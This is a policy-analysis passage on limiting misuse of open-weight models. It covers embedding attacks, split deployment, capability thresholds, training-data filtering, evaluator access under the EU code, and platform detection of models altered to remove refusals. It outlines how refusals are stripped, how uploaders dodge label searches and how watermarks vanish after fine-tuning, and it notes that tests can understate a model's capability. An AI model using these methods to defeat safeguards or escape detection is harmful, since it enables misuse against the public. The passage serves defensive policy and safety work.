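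Some technical forms of partial access could let users supply embeddings again. In split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. If the user's device runs the first layers, the server receives lists of numbers instead of text, and the user could alter those numbers. If the server runs the first layers, it can accept only real tokens. Casper and colleagues also point out that an attacker may be able to reconstruct the private layers, and that the device and server have to communicate for every token, which slows the model down. Developers could instead encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs they have encrypted, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a leading model.

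A capability threshold focuses caution on the models that could do the most harm. Özcan and colleagues favour a tiered system in which developers release more powerful models only after showing they can manage the risks. This is more sensible than treating a small model like a frontier one, but it depends on accurate testing, and a model that refuses during the test may look less capable than it is. A threshold set relative to other models, like DeepSeek's, also rises when a competitor releases something stronger. Withholding a model doesn't stop another company from publishing one just as dangerous.

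Filtering the training data also helps against embedding attacks, but the developer has to decide on it early and may discover a mistake only after an expensive training run. It may also suit cybersecurity poorly, because defending computers requires much of the same knowledge as attacking them. O'Brien and colleagues succeeded with filtering on smaller models, but Casper and colleagues cite one test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter, though developers often publish too little to compare. A developer who filters should therefore still run tampering tests before release.

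Hosted access for researchers allows some outside scrutiny while keeping the weights private. Under the EU code, developers must generally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections partly address the worry that a company would silence its critics, but the company still sets the criteria for selecting evaluators. An evaluator with only a text interface also couldn't study embedding attacks, so the developer would have to provide gradients and a way to supply embeddings.

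Immediate release is easy to defend for a model well below the capability of the best open-weight models. If a model would surpass them in a dangerous area, the strongest case is for tampering tests and staged access first, so that the developer can still choose never to publish the weights if the tests go badly.

### Rules on hosting platforms

Platforms such as Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of models altered to remove refusals, can remove models that break their content rules or limit who can download them. This can't affect copies people have already downloaded, but it could make altered models harder to find.

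Licences offer limited help in preventing misuse. DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows people to modify and redistribute them. Stricter terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

Platforms also struggle to find the models that break their rules, according to Casper and colleagues. They can easily search for labels such as "uncensored", but an uploader can leave the label out. To find unlabelled models, a platform would have to run them and examine their answers, which is expensive when people upload thousands of models.

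Even a good automatic test for models whose refusals have been removed would make many mistakes. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. Suppose 6,500 of them have been altered in this way, and a test catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 5,850 altered models and 1,935 others, so about a quarter of its flags would be wrong. Some of the altered models may also have legitimate uses, such as safety research, so staff would need to review the results before removing any models.

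Platforms could instead trace where a model came from. Researchers can often tell from the weights whether one model descends from another, but mapping everything on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also handle merged models poorly. Watermarks, which are identifying signals built into a model, can become undetectable after fine-tuning, pruning or merging. Tracing can also show only that someone changed a model, not whether the change removed its refusals.

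A rule about altered models might not cover attack embeddings shared as a file. To restrict them, a platform would need a rule about files designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and would have to test each file with the model it was made for. Banning the whole file type would also block ordinary soft prompts, which look much the same as attack embeddings but have harmless uses.
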